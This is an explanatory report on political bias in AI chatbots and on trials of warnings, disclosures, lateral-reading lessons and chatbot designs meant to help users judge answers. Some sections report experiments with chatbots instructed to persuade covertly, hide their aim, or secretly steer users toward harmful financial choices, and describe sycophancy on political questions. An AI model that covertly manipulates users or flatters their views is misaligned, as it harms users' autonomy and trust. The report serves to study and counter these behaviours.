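OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* used about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded with different political slants. A model graded the answers for five faults, including stating a political opinion as the chatbot's own, covering one side more fully, and echoing the user's charged language. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to real users showed any political bias. That figure is low partly because it covers all of ChatGPT's answers, most of which have nothing to do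 with politics.

In both tests, the company wrote the questions and used its own model as the main grader. Independent researchers could fix that. A more basic objection is that there is no neutral standard. Anthropic says there is no agreed definition of political bias, and Dragomir and colleagues accept that another panel of experts might have scored neutrality or balance differently on subjects such as secularism or caste.

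One reply is that a paired test doesn't need a neutral midpoint, because it only measures whether a chatbot treats two sides alike. This works well for effort and politeness but less well for content, where equal treatment is right only if the question is open. A chatbot that argued equally well for and against human-caused climate change would score perfectly on symmetry but mislead its users. Somebody still has to decide which questions should get equal treatment, which is the point in dispute between Hand's criterion and the political one.

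Another reply is to have people with different politics judge the answers. The screenshot experiment suggests that people on both sides of a political divide can accept moderate answers, which may be enough for a product that millions of people share. It doesn't show that those answers are correct, and American raters can't represent French or Indian ones. The objection defeats any claim to have measured neutrality itself, but not the narrower finding that Llama 4 treated the two sides differently more often than Claude did.

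### Whether the answer follows the user

Sycophancy on political questions seems to affect emphasis more than basic facts. The leading questions in the June audit all pushed towards a false claim, and the models nearly always resisted. OpenAI, by contrast, found that its models stayed close to objective on neutral questions but showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones, and that strongly liberal wording had the largest effect. An MIT study of 16 million election answers from 2024, described by Fortune (2025), also found chatbots sensitive to steering, though the models it tested are now two years old.

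The language of a question can also affect the answer. NPR cites a study in *Nature* in which models described China's government more favourably when asked in Chinese than in English.

These results probably understate the problem for regular users. The June audit, the Hungarian one and the first two conditions in States United's second round all used sessions with no history. States United also tried a Google account with a history of browsing election-sceptic sites, but Google returned only lists of links for that account, so the test couldn't show whether the history would change the wording of answers. None of these audits measured what a chatbot tells a student who has argued for votes at 16 over several weeks with memory switched on. De la Fuente and her colleagues call their results a best case, partly because longer conversations could bring out sycophancy.

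### What to accept and what to check

Suppose a student asks about voting at 16 and gets the invented answer from the start, which gives Austrian turnout figures, a prediction for Britain and a verdict. The student can reasonably accept basic, well-documented facts, such as that Austria lets 16-year-olds vote, and a chatbot's clear rejection of a false story that fact-checkers have already covered. Errors still occur in both cases, but a student using ordinary search results would make them too.

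Students should check anything that has changed recently or differs from place to place, such as the progress of the bill, the current rules in Wales and any deadline, ideally on an official site. It helps to ask about the rule directly instead of relying on a passing mention. Students should check statistics at their source. They should also compare a list of arguments, candidates or parties with one from elsewhere, because an accurate list may still leave something out.

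The chatbot's prediction that turnout would rise in Britain deserves less trust than the Austrian figures, since none of these audits scored forecasts. Its conclusion that the reasons for votes at 16 outweigh the worries has no accuracy score either. A voting advice website is better than a chatbot for matching a student with a party. A student who asks for the best case against votes at 16 should do so in a new chat with memory off.

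## Trials of warnings and disclosures

Checking an answer takes effort, and most people skip it, but they can read a warning in seconds. A school or company could put one above every chat window. Three trials published in 2026 tested warnings on political topics. In all three, people changed their views less after reading that a chatbot might be trying to persuade them or might be biased against their party. It is much less clear whether the warnings helped anyone judge when to trust a chatbot.

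### A general notice about persuasion

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two studies with 3,208 Americans recruited online. Before talking to a chatbot, some participants read a short notice saying that chatbots can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, "can be 'prompted' to persuade or manipulate", and may emphasise one side of an issue. The notice didn't say that this particular chatbot would do so, although the chatbot had instructions to.

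In the first study, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. They answered five questions before and after the conversation, including which of two organisations should receive a $100 donation. In the second, 1,216 people each talked with Grok 4.5 about one of 15 questions, such as whether to raise the minimum wage or keep the death penalty for murder. The chatbot argued against each participant's starting view, or for a randomly chosen side if that view was near the middle of the scale.

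The notice reduced the shift towards the chatbot's side by 1.8 points out of 100 in the first study and by 3.2 in the second, where the result was just short of statistical significance. Another group in the second study read the same notice plus a statement of which side the chatbot was instructed to argue, and their shift was 3.5 points smaller than the control group's. Naming the side had no measurable added benefit, but the study was too small to rule out one of two or three points.

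Combining both studies, Orchinik and Rand estimate that the warnings cut attitude change by 48.1%, with a 95% interval from 36.8% to 59.5%. In points, the effect on people's final views was fairly small. Views moved by an average of 8.4 points without a warning, and the warnings reduced that movement by 2.1 points, or about a quarter. The two percentages differ because Orchinik and Rand converted each topic's result to a percentage before averaging, and the averages weight the topics differently.

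Some of the 8.4 points may not be persuasion. Someone who answers 90 at first will often give a slightly lower answer the second time even without being persuaded, and the chatbot always argued for a lower answer. This drift should be the same with and without a warning, so the groups can still be compared fairly. If anything, the warnings removed more than 48% of the real persuasion.

The trial randomly assigned people to read the notice, so the information itself must have caused the difference. Fisher and colleagues could show only a correlation, in which people who said they knew more about AI shifted less.

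### Telling people what the chatbot is trying to do

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested a more explicit disclosure on 1,500 UK adults with a mean age of 46. Each participant talked for two to six turns with a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. The chatbot argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of an unnamed campaign, using the fact-heavy prompt that had worked best for Hackenburg and colleagues.

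One group saw no notice. A second saw a card with the European Commission's "AI generated" badge and a sentence saying that the chatbot was not a person. A third saw the same card with an added message that the chatbot "is instructed to change your opinion". The third group's card also named the position the chatbot would argue for, quoted its instructions and stated that it was supposed to hide its aim. The cards stayed up for at least ten seconds, and a banner repeated the main point throughout the chat.

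| What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label, intent and instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI label made no meaningful difference, perhaps because 98% of the people who saw no notice already knew they were talking to a chatbot. But labels can also fail when people don't already know that AI is involved. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a written message about a little-discussed policy, such as paying college athletes. Only 31% of those who saw no label guessed that an AI had written it. The messages moved people's views by 9.7 points on average, and the effect did not differ significantly between people told that the author was an "expert AI model", people told that it was a human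 expert, and people shown no label. The word "expert" may have offset some suspicion of AI.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI. These results suggest that such disclosure probably won't make chatbots less persuasive, though it may be worth doing for other reasons.

Only 79% of the people who saw the full disclosure correctly remembered it afterwards. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that it reduced persuasion by 8.6 points among people who took it in. They can't tell which part of the disclosure caused the reduction, because everyone who saw it was shown the aim, the method and the instruction to conceal it together.

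### Calling the chatbot biased

In the trial by DiGiuseppe and Robison, the chatbot's task was to correct people by arguing truthfully for the view of most academic economists. One group read the strong message with the photograph of Sam Altman, two groups read milder messages, and one saw no message.

| Message before the conversation | Average fall in agreement with the belief (scale of 0 to 4) | Reduction in persuasion |
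|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | |
| Training data leans towards the other party | 0.93 | 23% |
| The same, plus Altman's links to that party | 0.86 | 28% |

The share of people who completely abandoned the belief fell from 34% without a warning to 22% with the strongest warning. If the economists are right, the warning led roughly one person in eight to keep a mistaken belief.

The last group read that no AI system is perfectly neutral, that companies try to reduce bias, and that answers are best treated as "helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth". This message had no detectable effect. Of these messages, it is the most similar to the small print under many chat windows. Orchinik and Rand's notice was also general, but it worked, perhaps because it raised the possibility that someone had set the chatbot up to persuade. This is only a plausible explanation, since the two trials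 differed in other ways too.

DiGiuseppe and Robison warned Republicans and Democrats about ChatGPT using opposite descriptions of its training data, then had everyone talk to the same model. The warning reduced persuasion in both parties, with no significant difference between them, even though the two descriptions can hardly both be right. After the experiment, the researchers told participants that research on the direction of AI bias was inconclusive. A warning evidently doesn't have to be accurate to make people resist persuasion, so a politician who wants supporters to ignore a chatbot's corrections could use one as easily as a teacher could.

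### Why a warning might work

The usual explanation is persuasion knowledge theory, which Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed in 1994 to explain how consumers cope with persuasion. People learn from experience how others try to influence them. When they recognise a tactic, they interpret the message differently. For example, they no longer take a statistic about turnout as plain information and start to wonder why the speaker chose it. They may then look for flaws, think of counterarguments or give the message less weight. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) notes that a disclosure can also change what people think of a source without changing how they respond to its argument.

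The theory predicts that revealing a chatbot's aim will matter more than revealing that it is a chatbot, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found this. Compared with the label alone, their full disclosure raised participants' awareness of being persuaded by 0.7 points on a seven-point scale and their reports of arguing back by 0.5. In the conversations, 15.5% of people who saw the full disclosure used explicit phrases of disagreement, compared with 7.1% of those who saw neither the disclosure nor the label. People who saw the full disclosure didn't leave early or become noticeably angrier.

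This doesn't prove that arguing back caused the resistance, because participants answered the questions about arguing back after giving their final opinion, and someone who hadn't changed their mind might remember arguing more. DiGiuseppe and Robison also found more arguing back but explain it as partisans defending their own side. Both explanations could be right. Orchinik and Rand's notice didn't mention parties, so partisan loyalty can't be necessary for a warning to work, though it may add to the effect.

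### Warnings that didn't work

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had people choose an e-book with a chatbot's help. One book in five was secretly sponsored. When the chatbot was instructed to push sponsored books, 61.2% of participants chose one. When participants also received a warning and saw a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book, 55.5% still did, a drop that could be due to chance. A promoted book may still be a good read, so knowing about the promotion gives people little reason to refuse it.

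Warnings also failed in a study closer to schoolwork. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, 2,582 participants in two experiments wrote about social issues, some with an AI that suggested how to finish their sentences and favoured one side. The attitudes of those who used the AI moved towards its position, and most of them didn't notice. Warning them before or after the task didn't reduce the effect.

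Persuasion knowledge theory suggests a reason. A student who reads a chatbot's case for votes at 16 can argue with it, but one who lets an assistant finish a sentence in their own essay may come to see the thought as their own and so not question it. Consistent with this, the influence was stronger when people wrote with the assistant than when they only read its suggestions. If this explanation is right, warnings may protect students who ask a chatbot for arguments better than they protect students who write with one.

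### Resisting a chatbot and judging it

A warning that halves a chatbot's influence can also lead students to reject correct answers. Suppose a student hears ten correct claims and ten wrong ones, and accepts eight of the correct ones and six of the wrong ones. Their discernment, the gap between the two acceptance rates, is 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20. If a warning halves both rates, the student accepts four correct claims and three wrong ones, and their discernment drops to 0.10. A warning calibrates trust only if it lowers acceptance of wrong answers more than acceptance of correct ones, and researchers can measure this only if participants receive both.

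None of the three trials meets this condition, and neither does a fourth, which produced the largest reduction. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 American adults seek personal advice from a chatbot that secretly steered them towards harmful choices, for example with their money. For some participants, the interface tagged the manipulative replies and explained the tactics on request.

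| Trial | What the chatbot did | Reduction in influence | Both good and bad answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchinik and Rand | Argued against people's views on disputed policies | 48% | No, nobody scored the answers |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Argued for one side, mostly with accurate facts | About half | No, one kind of chatbot |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | Corrected beliefs that most economists reject | 23% to 28% | No, only corrections |
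| Smith and colleagues | Gave advice with a harmful hidden aim | 78% | No, only harmful advice |

The warnings, subjects and chatbots all differed between the last two rows, so comparing them doesn't show that people resist bad advice more than good advice. Smith and colleagues found that people who had the tags became warier, but only about 1% of their 1,927 messages asked the chatbot for sources or proof.

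The UK result is hard to classify as good or poor calibration. An automated fact-check rated 95.7% of the chatbot's 12,681 claims accurate, so the disclosure mostly blocked persuasion by true statements. People could reasonably believe all of those statements and still be reluctant to change their opinions, because the chatbot left out the other side's facts, but it would be a mistake to reject the statements themselves. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured opinions about the policies and didn't ask whether people believed the individual claims, so we can't tell which response occurred.

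Orchinik and Rand found that overall trust in generative AI fell by only 0.8 points out of 100, which could easily be chance. They think this shows that the warning was at least partly targeted, and call for research on making people more discerning instead of more sceptical in general. But a stable rating of AI in general doesn't show that a warned student would believe the next accurate answer. DiGiuseppe and Robison's message also barely lowered trust in AI chatbots, yet it prevented a good deal of correction.

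Researchers have come closer to a proper test outside politics. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which 400 people solved logic problems and estimated numbers from images with AI advice. A permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that only implied the answer each reduced overreliance in at least some versions of the task. But they generally didn't improve appropriate reliance, and in some versions people grew more confident after relying on the AI inappropriately. Warnings on political answers could have the same problems.

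Experience with chatbots may not teach students when to trust them either. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which people who never learned the right answers were as easily persuaded by a model that had been wrong four times in a row as by one that had been right each time. People relied less on inaccurate models only after learning the right answers. Students can get that kind of correction on a turnout figure, but not on a chatbot's opinion about whether 16-year-olds should vote, which nobody can mark right or wrong.

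Researchers need a different standard for such verdicts. A reasonable one is that a warning should make a chatbot less persuasive if it has instructions to argue one side, but not if it is balanced. A disclosure of intent could meet this standard simply because it would appear only on chatbots with such instructions, while a general notice would appear on both kinds. In Orchinik and Rand's second study, the general notice worked about as well as naming the chatbot's actual side, so people seem to have become wary without knowing anything about the particular chatbot. They might have been just as wary of a balanced one. One advantage of the general notice is that it doesn't rely on the operator's honesty, since a campaign that wants to hide its aim won't volunteer a disclosure of intent.

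A better trial would randomly assign people to a balanced or one-sided chatbot, have both chatbots make some false claims, and warn half of each group. It would then ask people what their opinions are, which claims they believe, and which they would check. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) recommends a similar standard for health information, after finding that warnings about risk changed how much people trusted chatbots but not their confidence in deciding when to rely on them.

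### Students and warnings they see every day

None of the three trials provides a result for school pupils. The UK trial included 160 people aged 18 to 24, or about 53 per group if they were split evenly. The margin of error on the disclosure's effect for this age group would be about 7 points either way, as large as the effect.

Students could respond to warnings more strongly or more weakly than adults. A 17-year-old who has met fewer campaigners and salespeople may learn more from hearing that a chatbot can be set up to persuade. But people need counterarguments to resist by arguing back, and a student with no view on votes at 16 has fewer of them. In the UK trial, people who already disliked a policy argued back more.

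Students also usually start the conversation themselves and want help, whereas the UK participants were talking to a campaign's chatbot. On an ordinary homework question, a notice about persuasion would often be a false alarm, and people would likely learn to ignore it.

In each of these trials, people received a warning for a single conversation and gave their opinions soon afterwards. Nobody knows whether the protection lasts a week, or whether a student might forget the warning but remember the argument. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr say the effect may weaken as users get used to the disclosure, and Smith and colleagues cite research in which people stopped noticing repeated computer security warnings. When Smith and colleagues tested an early version of their interface with 12 people, hardly anyone used the panel that was always on screen.

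People may already be paying less attention to familiar labels. In the UK trial, 29.5% of those who saw no AI label later said they had seen one.

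## Trials of teaching, reflection prompts and chatbot design

A warning can make students wary of a chatbot without showing them how to check its answers. Lessons can teach them how, and teachers can repeat the lessons until checking becomes a habit. So far, researchers have mostly tested lessons about websites, so the results apply only partly to chatbots.

### Teaching lateral reading

In 2019, students at all six high schools in Lincoln, Nebraska, took part in a trial of lateral reading, the method fact-checkers use. *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, 2021) compared 271 students who had six lessons on online reasoning during their government course with 228 who took the usual course. Teachers received training before giving the lessons, which lasted 50 minutes to an hour each and were spread over three months.

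One lesson used two sources whose appearance is misleading. The Against Malaria Foundation's website has a .com address and a plain design, and it asks for money, but a short search shows it is a well-respected charity. The second source was a tweet about health from a doctor with more than 280,000 followers. A search shows he sells supplements and that American regulators warned him about illegal claims for his products. The teacher judged each source by its appearance, then groups of students searched for information about it, and the class discussed which method had taught them more. Including the charity was a good choice because students saw that checking a source can raise their trust in it as well as lower it.

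In the test after the lessons, students had to spot a conflict of interest in an article about young people's spending that was "presented by the Bank of America", and judge a climate website funded by fossil fuel companies. They also had to choose between two sources in each of several pairs, such as a US Department of Labor chart on the minimum wage and an infographic with no source listed. *It doesn’t take long to learn how to spot misinformation online* (Andrews, 2022) reports that the taught students' scores doubled by the end of the semester but reached only half of the possible points, so they must have started at about a quarter.

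Some of that rise could have come from the second test being easier, since it used different websites and posts. In an earlier pilot with 441 students, the size of the gain depended partly on which version of the test came first. Comparison with the control group corrects for this, and the taught students improved significantly more.

Students who had merely become suspicious of everything would also have done well on the Bank of America article and the climate website. But suspicion wouldn't have helped them choose between the two minimum wage sources, because one was trustworthy. The test therefore comes close to measuring discernment, but a total score can't show how much of the improvement was extra suspicion.

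Later studies also found gains in Canada. Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction Increases Canadian Students' Preference for and Use of Lateral Reading Strategies*, studied 2,278 middle and high school students who took a course called CTRL-F. Before the course, students favoured some lateral reading strategies but rarely used them. Afterwards they used them more than a control group did, although only 316 of the students who took the course were in classes with matched controls. CIVIX, the organisation behind the course, reports in *The Evidence* that students read laterally 11% of the time beforehand and 59% a week after it ended, with no decline after six weeks. The share of answers that gave meaningful context, such as who ran a website, rose from 9% to 50%.

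At Georgia State University, 3,488 students in an introductory government course worked through 150 minutes of online material on fact-checking. According to the Digital Inquiry Group's *College students are bombarded by misinformation, so this professor taught them fact-checking*, their scores rose by 18% over the semester. This compares students' scores with their own earlier ones, so the rest of the course may account for some of the gain.

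Pimentel's *Science Education for the Internet Age* describes how high school science students also learned to investigate who was behind a website. They looked for conflicts of interest, relevant expertise and agreement with the scientific consensus. The first two criteria work on political sources too. The third works for some facts in a political argument but not for questions of value, such as whether 16-year-olds ought to vote, on which there is no consensus.

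The strongest evidence on politics comes from India. *Countering Misinformation Early* (Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 13,500 students aged 13 to 18 in 583 villages in Bihar. The taught group had four 90-minute classes on health misinformation over 14 weeks, with homework in between, while the control group had English classes. The classes improved students' ability to tell true information from false by 0.32 standard deviations, and by 0.26 in a follow-up with 2,059 students four months later. The follow-up also included political news, which the classes had never covered, and the improvement there was 0.31 standard deviations. That would put the average taught student ahead of about 62% of the control group.

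This result is encouraging, because students can't have lessons on every political claim they will meet. But the study's conditions were very different from those of a British teenager using ChatGPT. Only about one in ten of the Indian students owned a mobile phone, and the curriculum taught scientific knowledge and social norms as well as ways to check information.

Lateral reading may also be more than one skill. In *Discussing Credibility and Corroboration*, McGrew and Reynolds (2026) studied students' discussions during lessons that taught two tasks as lateral reading: checking whether a source is credible and checking whether a claim is accurate. They concluded that the tasks involve different kinds of reasoning and that teachers should teach them separately.

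This distinction matters more with chatbots because the same company is behind every sentence, so students have to check individual claims. Much of the Nebraska test was about judging sources, so a class could do well on it and still be poor at checking a chatbot's answer.

### A trial with no lasting effect

In *Investigating the long-term impact of misinformation interventions in upper secondary education*, Nygren and Efimova (2025) got much less encouraging results from 459 students (average age 17.5) at one Swedish school. In December 2023, 198 of them played Bad News, a game in which players spread disinformation to learn how it works. Another 182 used the News Evaluator, which teaches students to judge news items with tools such as reverse image search. The other 79 did neither. Each activity took about half an hour and led into a class discussion in the same lesson. Some classes also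 had lessons on judging sources in subjects such as history or science.

In April 2024, none of this teaching had a statistically significant effect on how students rated true and false news. For the News Evaluator, the test included one true and one false Facebook post, which students rated from 1 (very unreliable) to 7 (very reliable).

| | Control, before | Control, after | News Evaluator, before | News Evaluator, after |
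|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of the true post | 2.54 | 2.58 | 2.43 | 2.94 |
| Rating of the false post | 3.46 | 3.68 | 3.72 | 3.83 |
| Used a digital tool to check | 14% | 15% | 12% | 13% |

Both groups found the false post more believable than the true one, before and after. The gap shrank from 1.29 points to 0.89 in the News Evaluator group and grew from 0.92 to 1.10 in the control group. This looks like a modest improvement in discernment, but two posts and 79 control students are too few to distinguish it from chance.

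The trial could easily have missed a real effect. Nygren and Efimova planned for about 1,000 students and calculated that this would let them detect an effect of about 0.33 standard deviations. They ended up with fewer than half that number, and the effect that lasted four months in India was only 0.26. Some students also complained that the questionnaire was too long, so they may have answered the later questions carelessly.

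The figures for digital tools are harder to explain away. In earlier studies, more than half of students used such tools soon after the workshop, but in this study only 13% did so three months later. Students may have remembered how to search but not thought it worth the effort, which is consistent with how untaught students and adults behave when nobody makes them check.

The amount of teaching is a likely reason for the different results. The students in Nebraska and Bihar had five or six hours spread over at least three months, compared with a single lesson for the Swedish game or workshop. However, the Swedish subject teaching had no clear effect either, and Uppsala University's *Source criticism in school requires more than isolated interventions* describes it as spread over three lessons. Only 18 students had the science lessons and 21 the art lessons, so the results for those two subjects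 are especially uncertain.

The tests in Nebraska and Canada also came at most six weeks after the teaching, so we don't know whether any effect lasted longer. But students in Bihar kept most of their improvement for four months.

Teachers' preparation may also have made a difference. The Swedish teachers got a briefing and a short manual, while those in Nebraska had professional development. McGrew's *Challenging Approaches* analyzed lesson videos from six high school teachers and found that both students and teachers regularly voiced weak ways of judging information. A teacher who trusts every .org address, for example, could undermine the lesson.

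No trial has given some classes one lesson and others six, then tested them all a few months later. Until one does, several lessons spread over a term are probably a better choice than a single workshop. In *Digital Literacy Isn't a One-Off Lesson. How Teachers Can Build Students' Skills* (Prothero, 2026), James Damico, an education professor at Indiana University, makes the same case by comparing digital literacy skills to playing the piano.

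More practice could still teach students to distrust true information as well as false. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Common measures such as fact-checks and media literacy tips reduced false beliefs but also made people more sceptical. In the Swedish school, students who scored higher on a scale of open-minded thinking rated both false and true news as less reliable. A teacher could mistake this general distrust for critical thinking. Including some trustworthy sources in every exercise, as the Nebraska lessons did, would make the mistake easier to notice.

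### Checking the voting-age answer

Educators have begun to adapt these lessons to chatbots. The Digital Inquiry Group's *AI Chatbot Claims*, made with the civics education organisation iCivics, has students investigate a chatbot's claims by lateral reading. iCivics' *Artificially Speaking* offers the same lesson for grades 6 to 12 (roughly ages 11 to 18), with the added goal that students can explain how chatbots produce information. A 60-minute lesson from CRAFT, a Stanford University collection of classroom materials on AI, also covers how to ask a chatbot for better information (Mah, in *How do I fact-check AI search results?*).

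The method needs some additions for a contested political question. Suppose a student gets the invented answer in favour of votes at 16, and the chatbot has linked its claim about Austrian turnout to a campaign group's website. The student could work through it like this:

1. **Separate the claims.** The student copies the four sentences onto separate lines and labels them: a fact about Austria, a prediction for Britain, a value premise about who deserves a say, and a judgement about which reasons win.
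2. **Trace the citation.** The student opens the campaign page, finds where it got its figures and goes to the original research. If that is Zeglovits and Aichholzer's study, it covers one election in Vienna in 2010 and another in Krems in 2012. "In Austria" is too broad, so the student rewrites the claim with the places and dates.
3. **Search for independent sources.** This takes two searches, one for the group and one for the claim. For the first, the University of Maryland College of Education's *Lateral Reading* (2024) suggests typing the source's name and the word "credibility", then looking through the results for an organisation the student recognises before clicking. For the second, the student leaves out the group's name and searches for turnout among young Austrians in later elections. This might lead to Confrontations Europe's point that voting at 16 has lost its novelty there.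 That wouldn't make the old figures wrong, but it would weaken the prediction for Britain.
4. **Name the value premise and test it.** The student writes the premise as a general rule, such as "anyone who lives with a government's decisions should have a vote", and tries it on another case. Many young people in Vienna can't vote because they aren't Austrian citizens. The rule implies that they should be able to. A student who disagrees has to add a condition about citizenship, and then explain why citizenship should matter when age shouldn't.
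5. **Ask for the strongest opposing case.** In a new chat, the student asks for the best argument for keeping the voting age at 18 and checks its facts in the same way. It helps to note which of the four original sentences the argument attacks. An opponent who accepts the turnout figures but rejects the premise won't change their mind because of better statistics.
6. **Write a verdict with the chatbot closed.** The student gives a view, the main reason for it and something that would change it. "I don't know yet" is an acceptable verdict if the student can say what is missing.

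A student writing an essay might do all of this, but someone asking out of curiosity probably won't. The fourth step is the best one to keep when time is short, because it needs no searching and tests the part of the answer that searching can't settle.

Damico suggests a whole-class version in which students compare several chatbots' answers and discuss how they differ and what they miss. Since chatbots can share the same error, this should be better at revealing omissions than false claims. He also has students stand in different corners of the room according to their opinion and try to win each other over. He is fine with students changing their minds if they can support the change with evidence and didn't just give in to a good speaker or a friend. This is close to the distinction between persuasion and deference, which a teacher can explore by asking each student who moves what convinced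 them.

iCivics, the Digital Inquiry Group and CRAFT present their chatbot lessons without trial results. The website trials are a reason to expect some benefit from the first three steps of the procedure, but they didn't measure the last three.

The wider research doesn't fill the gap. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 818 papers available by October 2025 and found 20 with strong evidence of cause and effect. None of those 20 tested AI's effects on students in American schools. The studies of students mostly measured performance on tasks such as maths and writing, which is weak evidence of whether students trust the right answers.

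### Prompts that interrupt a search

Even students who know how to check an answer may forget to do it, so another approach is to remind them during the search. Singh, Guan and Rieh (2025), in *Enhancing Critical Thinking in Generative AI Search with Metacognitive Prompts*, asked 40 students at the University of Texas at Austin, aged 18 to 29, to research how AI is affecting education. The students used Perplexity for up to 25 minutes and took notes for an imaginary essay. Half also received questions that seemed to come from the note-taking software, though a researcher watching over Zoom chose when to send them.

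Metacognitive prompts direct people's attention to their own thinking. Some asked students whether an answer matched what they had expected, or whether anything in it was unclear. When a student seemed stuck on a single viewpoint, the researcher sent the prompt, "What perspectives might you be missing from your current understanding?" A final prompt asked for a summary of the main points.

| | With prompts | Without prompts |
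|---|---|---|
| Topics explored, on average | 4.9 | 2.6 |
| Questions asked, on average | 6.2 | 4.25 |
| Followed up an idea | 80% | 50% |
| Engaged with the sources | 75% | 60% |
| Added ideas of their own to the notes | 55% | 35% |

The first result is the most convincing. The difference in follow-up questions only just reached statistical significance, and Singh and colleagues compared nine measures of searching and thinking. If the prompts did nothing and the measures were unrelated, there would still be a 37% chance of at least one statistically significant difference. The other three differences in the table could be due to chance, including the one about students' own ideas, which was 11 students against 7.

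The students' comments help explain why they explored more topics. One realised that they had written down only the benefits of AI because Perplexity had mostly supplied benefits, and then asked about the drawbacks. Without prompts, six of the 20 students stopped within ten minutes, and four of those six had asked only the question they were given. One said the answer matched what they already believed, so it hadn't occurred to them that it might be wrong.

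A student who asks only why 16-year-olds deserve the vote could benefit from the same prompts. But the study didn't measure which claims students accepted or how much they trusted the answers, so it doesn't show whether prompts help students tell true claims from false ones. A student who explores five topics and believes every answer gets a broader view but may also pick up more false beliefs.

Prompts also seem to help the most confident students least. Some confident students ignored them, and others found that they interrupted their thinking. When the prompt asked for a summary, one student had Perplexity write one and then summarised that. A school could avoid this by having students write the summary on paper, but it would also need a way to notice when a student's search had become one-sided, which a researcher did in the study.

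### Chatbots that show more than one side

Developers could instead design chatbots to include opposing views in their answers. Dolan (2026), in *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust*, reports two studies of Infobot, a chatbot that offered adults eight news articles about climate change. Four supported climate action, and the others opposed it or called climate change a hoax. The first study compared 84 Americans who believed strongly in conspiracy theories with 93 who didn't. Each person read at least four summaries and then rated the chatbot.

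The conspiracy believers trusted Infobot more than the other group did and were more eager to use such a chatbot again. The researchers suspect the believers saw it as fair because it gave their views equal space. That explanation doesn't fit the first study very well, since the two groups held similar beliefs about whether humans are warming the planet. It fits the second study better, because the researchers selected its 58 participants for their beliefs about climate conspiracies in particular, and the believers again trusted the chatbot more.

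Neither study tested a one-sided version of Infobot, so we can't tell whether its balance caused the trust. Conspiracy believers might trust any chatbot more than they trust newspapers. People also didn't give both sides equal attention when offered both. In the first study, the believers opened about as many mainstream articles as the other group did, but spent less time reading them than reading the alternative ones.

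On climate change, more trust in such a chatbot isn't an improvement, because half of its articles argued against climate action or denied the problem. Shreya Dubey, who led the research, warns that the balance that made Infobot appealing could also make misinformation look legitimate. By Hand's criterion, a chatbot should present both sides of whether 16-year-olds ought to vote, but it shouldn't give equal space to a true and a false figure for Austrian turnout. A chatbot that balances whole articles can't treat these two cases differently.

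CivicChats, a chatbot about American ballot measures, is more ambitious. The University of Chicago team behind it wanted users to examine their reasons instead of receiving agreement or an endorsement. Users can record a position on a measure, change it later and choose between three kinds of conversation:

- **Q&A** explains what the measure would do and the main considerations on each side.
- **Argumentative** mode gives strong arguments against the user's position.
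- **Reflective** mode asks which values lie behind the user's view, what the view depends on and what would change it.

The first mode is the obvious starting point for a student with no opinion on the voting age. The second presents the opposing case automatically, so students don't have to think of asking for it. But like the chatbots in the persuasion experiments, it could also change a student's mind because the student defers to it or is misled by its argument.

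Reflective mode comes closest to giving students practice at the abilities Hills describes, because they have to produce the reasons themselves. It could still steer them through its choice of questions. For example, it is fair to ask a supporter of votes at 16 whether 12-year-olds should vote too, but less fair if the chatbot doesn't ask opponents an equally awkward question. The team built a second system, CivicEval, to check whether the chatbot's conversations are even-handed, suitably challenging and free of sycophancy, but it doesn't measure the chatbot's effect on users.

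In 2026 the team was running a trial to measure that effect, and had registered its plans in advance. The trial compares the three modes with alternatives that don't involve a chatbot. It measures how well people understand a ballot measure and its trade-offs, how confident they are in their decision, and how well they justify it.

The quality of people's justifications is the most useful of these measures for contested questions, and few of the other studies measure anything similar. Confidence is harder to interpret, since someone who discovers a good opposing argument may reasonably become less sure. The comparison also leaves out ordinary chatbots, so it won't show whether a student would do better with CivicChats than with ChatGPT. A good justification written straight after the conversation may also partly come from the chatbot. Asking participants to justify their vote again a few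 weeks later, and to apply the same reasons to a ballot measure they haven't discussed, would help show whether the reasons are their own.

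## What the effects could add up to across many users

Experiments usually measure how one conversation changes one person's views. Many conversations shape public opinion, so a small effect from each could still matter. The total effect depends on how many people ask, how much each person's views change, how much of the change lasts, and whether different chatbots shift views in the same direction.

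### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 young voters rate votes at 16 from 0 (strongly against) to 100 (strongly in favour). The figures below are assumptions, though each is near something researchers have measured:

- 210 of the voters ask a chatbot about it. In the caucusai poll, 21% of US voters under 35 expected to use one to learn about candidates.
- Each of them moves 5 points, about half the average shift that Hackenburg and colleagues found with chatbots instructed to persuade.
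- 40% of the change lasts, roughly what the same researchers found after a month.

If every chatbot pushes in favour, the people who asked end up 2 points higher and the other 790 stay where they were. The average for the whole group rises by 0.42 points:

$$0.21 \times 5 \times 0.40 = 0.42$$

If the chatbots push two-thirds of users in favour and one-third against, much of the movement cancels out:

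$$0.42 \times \left(\tfrac{2}{3} - \tfrac{1}{3}\right) = 0.14$$

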